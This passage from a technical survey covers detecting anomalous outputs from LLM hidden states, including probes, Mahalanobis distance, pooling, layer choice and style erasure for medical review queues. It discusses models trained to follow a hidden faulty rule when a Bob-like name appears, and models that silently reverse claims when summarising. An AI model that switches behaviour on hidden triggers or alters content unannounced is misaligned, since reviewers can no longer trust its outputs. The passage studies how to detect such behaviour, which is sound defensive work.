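Hidden states might also reveal something the text does not, such as a model using a faulty rule instead of its knowledge. To study this, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" was in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule when the name was "Bob". In one dataset, the models are asked whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere, and Bob's rule is to say yes if it is east of Greenwich. The answer for Paris is therefore yes under either name, while the answer for Sydney is no for Alice and yes for Bob. Every answer is one of two fixed words, so a difference in output style cannot explain the results.

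The detector used probes, which are simple classifiers that read hidden states. Mallen and colleagues trained one probe per layer to predict the right answer on Alice's easy questions. They joined the probes' outputs into one vector, fitted a Gaussian to the easy questions' vectors, and scored hard questions by MD. With the best types of probe, the detector distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95 over eleven datasets.

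Conflict between layers is one way this can work. Mallen and colleagues found that probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth even in Bob's prompts, while those on later layers sometimes tracked the answer the model was about to give. Suppose two probes have outputs with a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 on Alice's questions. If both outputs are 1, the squared MD is about 1. If one is 1 and the other is −1, the squared MD is 20, although each output is typical by itself.

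In that test, though, all the familiar prompts contained "Alice" and all the anomalous ones contained "Bob", so a detector could succeed just by distinguishing the names. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The reference set used four of the Alice-like names, and the test used the other twelve and twelve of the Bob-like names, so no test name appeared in the reference set. With Mistral 7B and MD on its activations, detection became worse or stayed the same on all but one dataset, and in many cases became much worse.

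#### Results by dataset

Johnston and colleagues compared several kinds of features from Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B:

- **Activations** are the raw hidden states.
- **Attributions** estimate how much the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would change if one replaced the output of each attention head, a component of the attention step, with its average.
- **Probe effects** estimate how far such replacements would reduce the accuracy of a probe that predicts the model's answer.
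- **Sparse features** come from a sparse autoencoder. The score is the number of features that are active on a test question but never were on the reference set.

The figures below are AUROCs averaged over layers. All the scores except the one for sparse features use MD.

| Dataset | Mistral: activations | Mistral: attributions | Mistral: probe effects | Llama: activations | Llama: attributions | Llama: probe effects | Llama: sparse features |
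|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.891 | 0.856 | 0.940 | 0.925 | 0.872 | 0.942 | 0.998 |
| Subtraction | 0.899 | 0.951 | 0.886 | 0.907 | 0.750 | 0.795 | 0.993 |
| Multiplication | 0.857 | 0.776 | 0.777 | 0.936 | 0.650 | 0.838 | 0.999 |
| Modular addition | 0.875 | 0.677 | 0.878 | 0.867 | 0.734 | 0.803 | 0.956 |
| Squaring | – | 0.891 | 0.905 | 0.930 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 1.000 |
| Hemisphere | 0.812 | 0.781 | 0.907 | 0.513 | 0.549 | 0.524 | 0.498 |
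| City population | 0.867 | 0.799 | 0.932 | 0.504 | 0.501 | 0.496 | 0.482 |
| Logical relation of two sentences | 0.549 | 0.543 | 0.809 | 0.525 | 0.544 | 0.556 | 0.499 |
| Science questions | 0.464 | 0.491 | 0.494 | 0.419 | 0.380 | 0.367 | 0.471 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.597 | 0.424 | 0.421 | 0.532 | 0.441 | 0.501 | 0.468 |

Detection worked well on arithmetic with both models, but on the other five datasets every Llama score was close to chance or below it. On three of these, the hemisphere, sentence-relation and science questions, Llama had not learned to treat the two kinds of names differently, so there was little to detect. It had learned to do so for city population and sentiment, but the scores failed to detect the difference.

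Some of the features gave very similar results. Across datasets and layers, the results for MD on activations had a correlation of 0.99 with those for sparse features, but only 0.60 with those for a score based on attributions and local density. The attribution score averaged 0.825 on Mistral's sentence-relation questions, where activations were near chance. This is some evidence that attributions can reveal a change in the model's method that raw distances miss. However, simply joining activations and attributions into one vector did not improve the results.

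#### What the detectors respond to

A detector that responded to wrong answers should do better on questions where Alice and Bob disagree. With MD on activations, Mistral's average AUROC was 0.790 on those questions and 0.828 on questions where they agree. Llama's averages were 0.712 and 0.750, respectively. The detectors therefore flagged correct answers about as readily as wrong ones.

One possible explanation is that the model uses Bob's rule for Paris as well, so the detector registers a change of method that happens to give the right answer. Another is that the detector responds to the model's recognition of a Bob-like name, regardless of what the model does next. Mistral's result on modular addition favours the second explanation. Training had failed to make its answers depend much on the name, but a detector using its activations still identified the Bob-like prompts with an AUROC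 of 0.875.

On the science questions, the detectors' errors seem to come from the content of the answers. The right answer was "yes" for more than 99% of the easy questions in the reference set and "no" for more than 99% of the hard ones in the test. Correct "no" answers therefore differed from the reference set and wrong "yes" answers resembled it, which may explain why several scores were below 0.5. Similarly, if nearly every answer in a reviewed set recommends treatment, a correct decision not to treat could look novel. The city-population questions had the same imbalance, but Mistral's scores there were high, so the imbalance does not always have this effect.

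Johnston and colleagues also tried methods that use the unlabelled test questions. One gives extra weight to directions in which the test data vary more than the reference set. On Mistral's sentiment questions, it averaged 0.746, compared with 0.597 for plain MD on activations. A review team could do the same with the unread outputs it already has. But unfamiliar outputs must be common enough to add noticeable variance, so the method may not help with a mistake that appears only once.

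### Choosing a layer

Mallen and colleagues proposed a rule for choosing the layer for a probe, based on their finding that middle layers generalise better than later ones. It selects the earliest layer l for which

AUROC(l) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (best AUROC − 0.5)

Each layer's AUROC measures how well its probe predicts the right answer on held-out familiar questions. The rule picks the earliest layer whose AUROC reaches a threshold, which is 0.88 if the best layer reaches 0.90. With AUROCs of 0.85 at layer 10, 0.885 at layer 14 and 0.90 at layer 20, the rule picks layer 14, provided no earlier layer reaches 0.88.

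A review team could apply the rule to probes for known types of error, but it would choose a layer where those errors are easy to detect, and a new error might show up best in another layer. Johnston and colleagues' results illustrate the problem. For MD on Mistral's activations, layer 25 scored 0.726 on the sentence-relation questions, well above the average of 0.549 over layers, but 0.384 on the science questions, below the average of 0.464.

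Combining the scores of all layers avoids having to choose one and often helps. With a local-density score on Mistral's activations, the AUROC for addition rose from an average of 0.855 for single layers to 0.999 for the combination. But combining layers can strengthen a misleading signal. With MD on Llama's attributions, the combination's AUROC for sentiment was 0.322, below the single-layer average of 0.441, while layer 31 alone reached 0.809.

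## Turning a long output into one vector

A wrong drug name may take up only three tokens of a 500-token discharge letter, and the pooling method largely determines whether they can affect the ranking.

### Four pooling methods

Suppose five tokens have the values 1, 0, 6, 0 and 2 on one coordinate. Averaging gives 1.8, last-token pooling gives 2, first-token pooling gives 1 and maximum pooling gives 6.

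Averaging, or mean pooling, gives every token the same weight. It weakens any signal that occurs in only a few tokens, and very different sets of tokens can have the same average.

Last-token pooling uses the last token's vector to represent the whole text because, in a model that processes text from left to right, only the last token can attend to all of it. According to *Causal2Vec* (2025), this vector depends heavily on tokens near the end, so a mistake in the opening paragraph may have little effect on it.

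First-token pooling can work in encoders whose tokens attend in both directions. In a left-to-right model, the first token is usually a fixed start marker that cannot attend to anything after it, so its hidden state is the same for every text.

Maximum pooling takes the largest value on each coordinate separately. It keeps a strong signal from one token however long the text is, but *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) warns that it also keeps outliers. It discards large negative values. For example, if the third token above had the value −6, the maximum would be 2. The resulting vector can also mix values from hundreds of tokens and resemble none of their individual vectors.

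*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling methods on three left-to-right models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using linear classifiers to detect 17 traits, such as an academic tone, in passages that were mostly 300 to 500 tokens long. The average AUROC was 0.770 for averaging, 0.764 for the last token, 0.748 for the maximum and 0.502 for the first token. A hierarchical method, which first pools chunks of the text, did best at 0.780. The gaps are small partly because nearly every method succeeded on the six easiest traits. On traits of medium difficulty, the hierarchical method beat the last token by 0.042 to 0.113.

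The tests for seven of the traits resemble the problem of near-copies, because the comparison passage was the same passage without the words that carry the trait, such as "because" for causation. On five of the seven, no pooling method did much better than chance, and Agarwal concludes that the hidden states at the chosen layer lack the information. The test design may be partly responsible, since a classifier trained on a near-copy of a passage with the opposite label will tend to mislabel the passage. This could explain why four of these traits averaged only about 0.4.

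The best method also depends on what a model has learned to store in each position. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2025) took embeddings from Mistral-7B without training it to produce them. Averaging scored 42.1 out of 100 on a test of finding scientific evidence, and the last token scored 0.4. *M3DR* (2025) trained a model to retrieve page images, and for that model the last token scored 49.3 and averaging 35.9. A prompt can have a similar effect. In *ReverseEOL* (2026), the last token did best with a prompt to condense the text into one word. In *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025), the last token and the average were within 1.4 points of each other, and the maximum was 1 to 2.5 points lower.

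A model or classifier trained with labels can learn to ignore irrelevant differences. An ordinary distance does not learn this, so pooling may matter more for a novelty score than these results suggest.

### How averaging dilutes a short error

Suppose that one direction in the space registers a certain kind of error, and that tokens within an ordinary answer vary along it with a standard deviation of 1. In a 500-token answer, an error shifts 10 tokens by 5. The average then moves by

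10 × 5 / 500 = 0.1

Whether 0.1 is a large shift depends on how much the averages of ordinary answers vary. If differences in topic and style give these averages a standard deviation of 0.5 in this direction, the error shifts the average by only 0.2 standard deviations, and the AUROC is about 0.56, barely better than chance. If all tokens were independent and answers did not otherwise differ, the average of 500 tokens would have a standard deviation of 1/√500, or about 0.045. The same error would then shift the average by 2.2 standard deviations, and the AUROC would be about 0.94.

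Real answers are much closer to the case with an AUROC of 0.56, because the tokens of one answer are not independent. They share a prompt, a patient and a format, and attention mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones. These influences shift all 500 tokens in the same direction, so averaging does not cancel them. In a 1,000-token answer, the same 10 tokens would move the average by 0.05, while the differences in topic and style could still be 0.5.

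Attention can also help, because later tokens attend to the wrong drug name and may shift too. If 400 of them moved by 0.25 each, the average would move by a further 0.2, and the total shift would be 0.6 standard deviations. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) tries both the average and the last token because deeper models may spread an error signal over many positions. Researchers would have to measure how far the effect of a wrong drug name or dose spreads in each model.

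In a 20-token answer, the same 10 tokens would move the average by 2.5. A pooled score that works on single sentences can therefore fail on full-length outputs.

### What averaging first throws away

One can compute the Mahalanobis distance (MD) of every token and average the scores, instead of averaging the vectors first and computing one MD. The two results differ by a term that measures how spread out the tokens are.

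Let h₁ to hₙ be the token vectors of an answer and h̄ their average. Use one fixed mean μ and one fixed covariance matrix S throughout. Each token's deviation from μ has two parts:

hₜ − μ = (h̄ − μ) + (hₜ − h̄)

Substituting this into MD(hₜ) = (hₜ − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (hₜ − μ) gives

MD(hₜ) = MD(h̄) + (hₜ − h̄)ᵀ S⁻¹ (hₜ − h̄) + 2 (h̄ − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (hₜ − h̄)

Now average over all n tokens. The deviations hₜ − h̄ add up to zero, so the last term vanishes:

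average of MD(hₜ) = MD(h̄) + average of (hₜ − h̄)ᵀ S⁻¹ (hₜ − h̄)

The average token-level MD equals the MD of the averaged vector plus the spread of the tokens within the answer. For example, in one dimension with μ = 0 and S = 1, two tokens at 3 and −3 average to 0, so the averaged vector has an MD of 0. The tokens have an average MD of 9, all from their spread.

In the 500-token example, the error adds 25 to the MD of each of the 10 tokens, which raises the answer's average MD by 0.5. Only 0.01 of this increase comes from the averaged vector. The other 0.49 comes from the spread, so averaging the vectors first loses 98% of the increase.

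The identity requires the same μ and S on both sides. In practice, a designer who averages first also fits S to averaged vectors, which vary less than single tokens, so the spread is not the only difference between the two scores. A large spread can also be harmless, for example in an answer that mixes prose with a table.

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, use covariance pooling, which keeps some of the information that averaging loses. It multiplies pairs of features within each token, including each feature with itself, and averages the products across tokens. If a feature is 3 on one token and −3 on another, its average is 0, but the average of its squares is 9. Sarfati and colleagues learn the features from forecasts labelled right or wrong, so a team would need labelled outputs to use the method as they do.

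Averaging token scores still dilutes a short error, because an increase of 25 in each of 10 tokens raises the average over 500 tokens by only 0.5. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, an ordinary token has an MD of about 4,096. Even if all tokens and directions were independent, the 500-token average would have a standard deviation of about 4 across answers, so an increase of 0.5 would be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

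Taking the highest token score avoids this dilution, because the other 490 tokens cannot lower it. But a rare brand name, a foreign word or an odd symbol can also score very high, and then a harmless answer ranks first. Longer answers have more chances to contain such a token. If one ordinary token in 1,000 exceeds a cutoff, about 5% of 50-token answers and 39% of 500-token answers will contain at least one.

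A compromise is to average the scores within a short sliding window and take the highest average, as *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) does with scores from trained classifiers. With a window of 10 tokens, an isolated token that scores 70 above normal adds only 7 to the window's average, while ten consecutive tokens that each score 25 above normal add 25. Windows therefore suit errors that span several tokens better than a single wrong digit, whose excess score would be divided by ten. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) also uses 10-token windows, as well as plain maxima, to keep a harmful passage from being diluted in a long prompt.

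### Token-level distances combined by a trained regression

*Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) tested whether token-level distances can identify a model's bad answers. The measure of success was the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 if a score discards the worst answers first and 0 if it does no better than discarding answers at random. The main models were Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

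Distances between averaged vectors did poorly. On most datasets, MD and relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) had ratios near or below zero at every layer. The exception was GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, where they still did no better than the probability the model assigned to its own answer.

Vazhentsev and colleagues suspect that the averaging causes the weak results, since the informative tokens probably differ from task to task. The task was also harder than detecting a new source, because good and bad answers to the same kind of question share a subject and a style. Ren and colleagues' distances were similarly weak at ranking summaries of articles from a single source.

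The new method works as follows:

1. Let the model answer a set of training questions, and keep the tokens of answers that pass a quality check.
2. Fit a Gaussian to these tokens' hidden states at each layer. For RMD, fit a second one to tokens from a broader dataset.
3. Compute the distance of every token in a new answer at every layer, and average over the tokens. This gives one score per layer.
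4. Compress the layer scores, which are highly correlated, into ten numbers. Train a linear regression to predict answer quality from these numbers, using training answers that the Gaussians have not seen.

Before any regression, token-level MD beat MD on averaged vectors on every dataset except one set of dialogue summaries, where the two were about equal. The middle layers usually worked best. The quality check in step 1 raised the ratio by 0.2 to 0.3 on medical questions and on TruthfulQA.

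The table shows rejection ratios for Llama on all eleven datasets. "Probability" is the model's probability for its own answer, "distances" is the regression on token-level RMD, and "both" adds the probability to the regression. The quality measure is accuracy for the last two datasets and AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual consistency, for the rest.

| Dataset | Maximum answer length (tokens) | Probability | Distances | Both |
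|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum (news summaries) | 56 | −0.13 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| SamSum (dialogue summaries) | 128 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| CNN/DailyMail (news summaries) | 128 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| PubMedQA (biomedical research) | 128 | −0.01 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| MedQUAD (medical questions) | 128 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 128 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| CoQA (reading comprehension) | 20 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
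| SciQ (science questions) | 20 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 20 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 256 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 3 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

The distances alone beat the probability on six datasets, and the combination beat it on eight. The largest gain was on multiple-choice questions with answers of at most three tokens, where pooling hardly matters. No answer was longer than 256 tokens, so the results provide little evidence about long reports. Still, the gains on medical questions and mathematics are substantial, and the method adds less than 8% to the model's running time.

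Vazhentsev and colleagues also tried to detect false claims within longer answers by Mistral 7B, scoring each claim individually. The regression on distances reached an AUROC of 0.647, slightly above the 0.620 for the claim's probability. CCP, a more elaborate score based on the model's probabilities, reached 0.716. Adding the distances to CCP raised this to 0.739, and a combination based on ranks reached 0.750.

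On most datasets, the method works nearly as well with 200 to 500 training examples as with thousands, but the examples have to come from a similar task. When the regression was trained only on other datasets, the ratio for "both" fell from 0.35 to 0.12 on TruthfulQA and from 0.58 to 0.30 on MedQUAD, below the ratio for the probability alone on each dataset. A combination based on ranks was more robust and had the best average rank in this test.

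The trained version is no longer a pure novelty score, because the regression learns which distances go with bad answers. If greater distance at some layer goes with good answers, the regression can use it as evidence that an answer is good. The Gaussians are also fitted only to good answers, so a mistake still counts as unfamiliar after a reviewer has checked it. The fortieth answer containing a levothyroxine overdose would get about the same score as the first. To find new mistakes, a reviewer would need to add all checked answers to the reference set, including the wrong ones, and leave out the regression.

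Without the regression, token-level distances are worse at finding errors. In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the average token-level RMD on six datasets with the small model Gemma 3 4B. Its AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was between 0.41 and 0.58 on five datasets and 0.69 on the sixth. The perplexity of the model's own answers did better on all six. The labels therefore probably account for much of the earlier success. The distances may still be useful for measuring novelty, which Xu and colleagues did not test.

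### Scoring sentences, claims and chunks

Another way to limit dilution is to pool over less text. One can split each output into sentences, claims or fixed-length chunks, score each piece's novelty against the pieces of the reference outputs, and use the highest score for the whole output. Davydov and colleagues use chunks of 50 to 500 tokens.

If the 10 shifted tokens lie in one 25-token sentence, that sentence's average moves by 2. Sentences vary more than whole answers do, so suppose their averages have a standard deviation of 1 in this direction. The error then shifts the sentence's average by about two standard deviations, ten times as many as for the whole answer. Taking the highest sentence score loses some of this gain, because in an answer with 20 independent, ordinary sentences, the chance that at least one lies more than two standard deviations above the mean is about 37%.

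A score for each piece also shows the reviewer where to look. But some mistakes are not in any single piece:

- **Missing content.** If an answer leaves out a warning, every sentence that remains may be familiar.
- **Wrong combinations.** "The patient is pregnant" and "Continue the losartan" may both occur in checked answers, while the dangerous combination does not.
- **Lost references.** "Take it twice a day" is right for some drugs and wrong for others. By itself, the sentence does not say which drug it means.

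Rewriting each sentence as a self-contained claim makes clear what words like "it" refer to, but the rewriting model may introduce mistakes. Late chunking, which Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026) describe in *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, avoids rewriting. The encoder reads the whole text, and the token vectors within each piece are then averaged, so the vector for "it" can carry information about the drug. However, the same sentence gets different vectors in different surroundings. In their tests, late chunking changed the embeddings of later pieces more than that of the first, compared with embedding each piece separately, so a familiar sentence could look new because of where it appears.

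Token-by-token matching, the method of ColBERTv2, avoids pooling, but summing the similarities brings back the dilution. If 490 tokens have a cosine of 0.95 with their best match and 10 wrong ones have 0.60, the total is 471.5, less than 1% below the 475 that 500 tokens at 0.95 would give. The lowest match would show the error more clearly, though a harmless rare word could cause the same drop.

Matching output tokens to the reference text can reveal additions, while matching reference tokens to the output can reveal omissions, such as a missing warning. Either direction requires storing 500 vectors for a 500-token output instead of one.

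### Length and position

Every encoder has a maximum input length. Early encoders like BERT usually stop at 512 tokens, according to *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (2025). If the software cuts off the rest, a mistake after that point cannot affect the score. Truncation can also make faithful texts look different, as may have happened with the longest rewrites in FOF-Bench.

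A model that accepts a long text may still encode it poorly. *Improving Text Embeddings with Large Language Models* (2024) hid a passkey in long texts and tested whether their embeddings captured it. Accuracy was 100% up to about 4,000 tokens and then fell quickly. Changing how the model represents token positions kept accuracy above 90% up to 32,000 tokens, but slightly reduced quality on shorter texts.

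Schuhmacher and colleagues measured how well an embedding represents each part of a long text. They joined three to six Wikipedia articles of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens each into one document, in every possible order, and compared the document's embedding with that of each article. Both encoders accept up to 8,192 tokens. One, mGTE, uses the first token, and the other, jina-v3, averages all tokens. These are the average cosines for documents with three articles:

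| Encoder | Language | First article | Second article | Third article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGTE (first token) | English | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| mGTE (first token) | German | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| jina-v3 (average) | English | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| jina-v3 (average) | German | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

Every article appeared in every position, so the differences come from position, not content. jina-v3 averages its token vectors with equal weight, yet it still favours the first article. One likely reason is that the vectors of later tokens contain information from earlier text. In mGTE, the first token attends more to the beginning of the text. Schuhmacher and colleagues reduced the bias without retraining by spreading that token's attention evenly over blocks of tokens, but they tested this only on mGTE.

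In a review queue, the same new mistake could therefore get a higher novelty score in the first paragraph than in the last. Reordering the paragraphs of a familiar answer could also make it look new. The effect may be smaller in real answers, because their parts are more alike than unrelated Wikipedia articles.

For left-to-right models, Ding and colleagues derive limits on how much one input token can change the pooled vector. Let Aⱼᵢ be the share of token j's final state that comes from input token i, with the shares for each j adding up to 1. With last-token pooling, the limit for token i is proportional to Aₙᵢ, its share in the last token. With averaging, it is proportional to its average share over all n tokens:

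(A₁ᵢ + A₂ᵢ + … + Aₙᵢ) / n

Averaged over all input tokens, both expressions equal 1/n, so a typical token in a 500-token answer gets no more than 1/500 of the total under either method. But averaging favours early tokens, because they can influence everything after them, while last-token pooling depends entirely on what the last token draws on. In a test with sentences joined into longer texts, the quality of last-token embeddings fell sharply with length, while the quality of averaged embeddings was much more stable.

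Length matters less than the variety of the content, as Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*. By "semantic shift" they mean a change of subject within one text, which is different from new content relative to a reference set. They prove that if one averages k sentence vectors of length 1 with an average pairwise cosine distance C, the average cosine distance between the sentences and the pooled vector is

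1 − √(1 − C(k − 1)/k)

With ten sentences, this is 0.09 if C is 0.2 and 0.32 if C is 0.6. The pooled vector resembles the individual sentences less as they become more varied.

To separate the effects of length and variety, Gao and colleagues lengthened sentences from scientific abstracts by repeating them, adding the sentences that followed them, or adding random sentences. Repeating a sentence ten times moved the embeddings only slightly closer together, while adding nine random sentences moved them closer by about three times as much. After repetition, a search for the text nearest to a given sentence almost always found the same text as before. After the other two changes, it found the same text in about 70% of cases or fewer.

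A long answer that covers diagnosis, dosing, diet and follow-up tends to have an embedding near the middle of the space, close to those of other long answers. A nearest-neighbour distance can then make it look familiar even if one section is new. The highest token score has the opposite bias, because long answers have more chances to contain a rare token. Comparing each output's score only with those of reference outputs of similar length can reduce both biases, but it does not restore detail lost in pooling.

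## Testing and correcting a space before using it to rank outputs

A team can combine the tests for false alarms and misses into one, using the kinds of output that reviewers will actually see.

### A crossed test

1. Choose outputs that contain a known error and keep them out of the reference set, which should contain other instances of the same error. Otherwise each output would be its own nearest neighbour and score 0.
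2. Reword a copy of each output without changing its facts, its error or its length.
3. Put a new error into another copy of the original, changing as few words as possible.
4. Put the same new error into a copy of the reworded version.
5. Score all four versions of every output and average the scores for each kind.

The four versions answer the same question at about the same length, so topic and length cannot explain the differences between them. These mean scores are invented for illustration:

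| | Familiar wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar error | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| New error | 1.5 | 4.5 |

New wording raises the score by 3.0 whichever error the output contains (the wording effect), and a new error raises it by 0.5 in either wording (the content effect). Halving every score would halve both effects and leave the queue unchanged, so a team should compare the effects with each other and with the spread of scores within each group, rather than judge either by its size alone.

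Suppose experts can read 100 of 1,000 outputs. Of the 1,000, 700 have a familiar error in familiar wording, 260 have a familiar error in new wording, 20 have a new error in familiar wording, and 20 have a new error in new wording. If every output's score equals its group's mean, the experts read the 20 new errors in new wording and then 80 familiar errors in new wording. They see none of the 20 new errors in familiar wording, which start at position 281, even though the AUROC for new errors is 0.86.

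An AUROC between two datasets can hide the problem completely. It usually compares familiar content in a familiar style with new content in a new style, which have mean scores of 1.0 and 4.5 here. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1, the AUROC is 0.99. A space with a wording effect of 0.5 and a content effect of 3.0 would have the same gap of 3.5 and the same AUROC, but it would put all 40 new errors at or near the front of the queue. Comparing new and familiar errors in familiar wording distinguishes the two spaces, with an AUROC of 0.64 for the first and 0.98 for the second.

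The test texts need checking because a language model that rewords an output may also change its meaning. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) changed one qualifier in each of 80 passages, for example from "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent". A model then reworded the rest of each passage but kept the altered sentence. A review of 24 of these rewrites found another possible change of meaning in 20.

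Other models are unreliable checkers unless their instructions are specific. Kaliutau asked four models whether the altered passages kept the original meaning. After the rewording, their rate of wrong approvals rose by 23 to 60 percentage points. One model approved a passage even though it described the change as a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". A short checklist covering negation, certainty, frequency, scope and causes lowered the rate by 24 to 76 points, but one model still approved 19 of the 80 passages. Experts should therefore read at least the test texts themselves.

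The same approach can help a team choose between encoders. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) compared four representations on pairs of posts by the same student and pairs by different students, and chose the one that separated the two kinds of pair most clearly. That project needed a space that reflects style. A reviewer would instead choose the encoder with the largest content effect relative to its wording effect.

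### Rewriting every output in one plain style

If no encoder passes the test, a team can remove much of the variation in wording before embedding by having a language model rewrite every new output and reference output with the same prompt. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) includes a suitable prompt, which asks for neutral sentence structure, word choice and tone, without figurative or emotional language. Output A and the familiar overdose answer might both become "Take 100 mg of levothyroxine every morning", while Output B would become the same sentence with losartan. The change of drug may still move the embedding only slightly, but differences in wording would no longer outweigh it.

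The evidence for this correction is indirect. In *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026), three language models rewrote 96 accounts of a bus journey in the styles of Proust, Céline and Yourcenar. After rewriting, the embeddings still reflected differences in style, along with patterns specific to each rewriting model. The prompts asked for distinctive styles, so a plain style should leave less variation. The distances also came from two-dimensional projections, which can distort them. Even so, the model-specific patterns are a reason to use one rewriting model for the whole queue and the reference set.

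A more serious risk is that the rewriting model silently corrects the error. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) had 22 versions of language models summarise 940 pairs of documents. Both documents in a pair used the same template, but one made a claim that models accept and the other made a conflicting claim. Every model reported the conflicting claims less faithfully, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported them as written in only 66.7% of cases. On safety-related documents, one version of the open model Tulu-3 silently reversed the claim in 46.9% of summaries, compared with 6.2% before preference training. Prompts designed to prevent such changes did not solve the problem.

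Summarising leaves more room for changes than rewording does, and newer models may behave differently. But a model might soften or fix a claim such as a thousandfold overdose, and small repairs also happen when the task is only to copy. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) asked models to transcribe pages in which some words had scrambled letters. Qwen3.5-4B restored the original spelling of 27% of those words, while Gemini 3 Flash restored none. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) even counts it as a strength that GPT-4.1-mini supplied parentheses a student had left out but evidently meant. Changing "milligrams" to "micrograms" in a review queue would be a similar repair, but it would make a dangerous answer look like a familiar correct one.

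A simple program can catch some of these repairs by comparing the numbers, units, drug names and negations before and after rewriting. If any differ, the team can send the original straight to a reviewer.

Rewriting also requires a language model to process every output. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) found that using a language model in place of an embedding model of comparable quality can cost up to 1,431 times as much. That is a different use from rewriting, so the figure is only a rough guide to what rewriting would cost.

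### Removing the directions that predict style

Linear concept erasure leaves the texts alone and changes their embeddings. Let x be an embedding and c a label for its style, such as 0 for the usual wording and 1 for a reworded version. Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, use a method called LEACE, which finds the matrix P that changes the embeddings as little as possible while removing their covariance with the label:

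minimise E‖Px − x‖² subject to Cov(Px, c) = 0

The solution is

P = I − W⁺(WΣ_xc)(WΣ_xc)⁺W, where W = Σ_xx^(−1/2)

Σ_xx is the covariance matrix of the embeddings, Σ_xc is their covariance with the label, and ⁺ marks a pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse when one exists. The corrected embedding is μ + P(x − μ), where μ is the mean embedding. With a single label, Σ_xc is one vector, s, and the correction simplifies to

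x̃ = x − s · [sᵀΣ_xx⁻¹(x − μ)] / [sᵀΣ_xx⁻¹s]

The fraction measures how strongly the embedding predicts the style label, and the formula subtracts s multiplied by that fraction. The amount subtracted differs between texts, so the distances between their embeddings change. Afterwards, on the embeddings used for fitting, no linear classifier can predict the label better than one that ignores the embeddings, although a non-linear classifier might.

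Fan and colleagues tested ten encoders on texts from different sources or in different languages. When they grouped a mix of US bill summaries and newspaper articles, the groups partly followed the source instead of the policy topic. Erasing information about the source raised the share of texts that matched their group's main topic from 38% to 55% with the encoder GIST-small. They also searched for the French version of a German court summary, or the reverse. Erasing information about language raised the share of searches in which E5-base ranked the right text first from 18% to 75%. MiniLM improved only from 1% to 3%, so erasure cannot make up for an encoder's failure to match content.

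The gains were largest where one direction accounted for much of the variation between embeddings. Erasure takes little compute, only one matrix multiplication per output. It did not reduce average performance on other legal and news searches. But it requires style labels with enough examples of each. Erasing the source of English news articles did not help when they came from dozens of outlets, many with only a few articles.

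Erasure can also remove the error if the labels are unbalanced. Suppose an embedding has one coordinate for wording and one for error, each −1 if familiar and 1 if new. In the unbalanced fitting data, 80% of new errors have new wording and 80% of familiar errors have familiar wording. The table shows each output's distance from a familiar error in familiar wording.

| Output | Before erasure | After erasure, balanced data | After erasure, unbalanced data |
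|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar error, new wording | 2.0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| New error, familiar wording | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| New error, new wording | 2.8 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

Erasure removes the wording coordinate and leaves the error coordinate intact when the data are balanced. If they are unbalanced, the error coordinate also predicts the wording, so LEACE subtracts 0.6 times the wording coordinate from the error coordinate. A new error in new wording then ranks below an old error in new wording. Texts made for a crossed test are balanced by design, so they are good data for fitting the erasure, but the team then needs a separate set of crossed texts to test the result.

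### Learning separate style and content vectors

Another approach is to split each embedding into a style vector and a content vector, then measure novelty with only the content vector. Kong, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Style Extraction on Text Embeddings Using VAE and Parallel Dataset*, assume that an embedding is the sum of a style part and a content part. Subtracting a Bible verse's embedding in one translation from its embedding in another should then cancel the content. A network trained on these differences could distinguish one translation's style from those of five others, though more clearly in some cases than in others. But a new output has no parallel version to subtract, so scoring it requires a network that can separate style from content in a single embedding.

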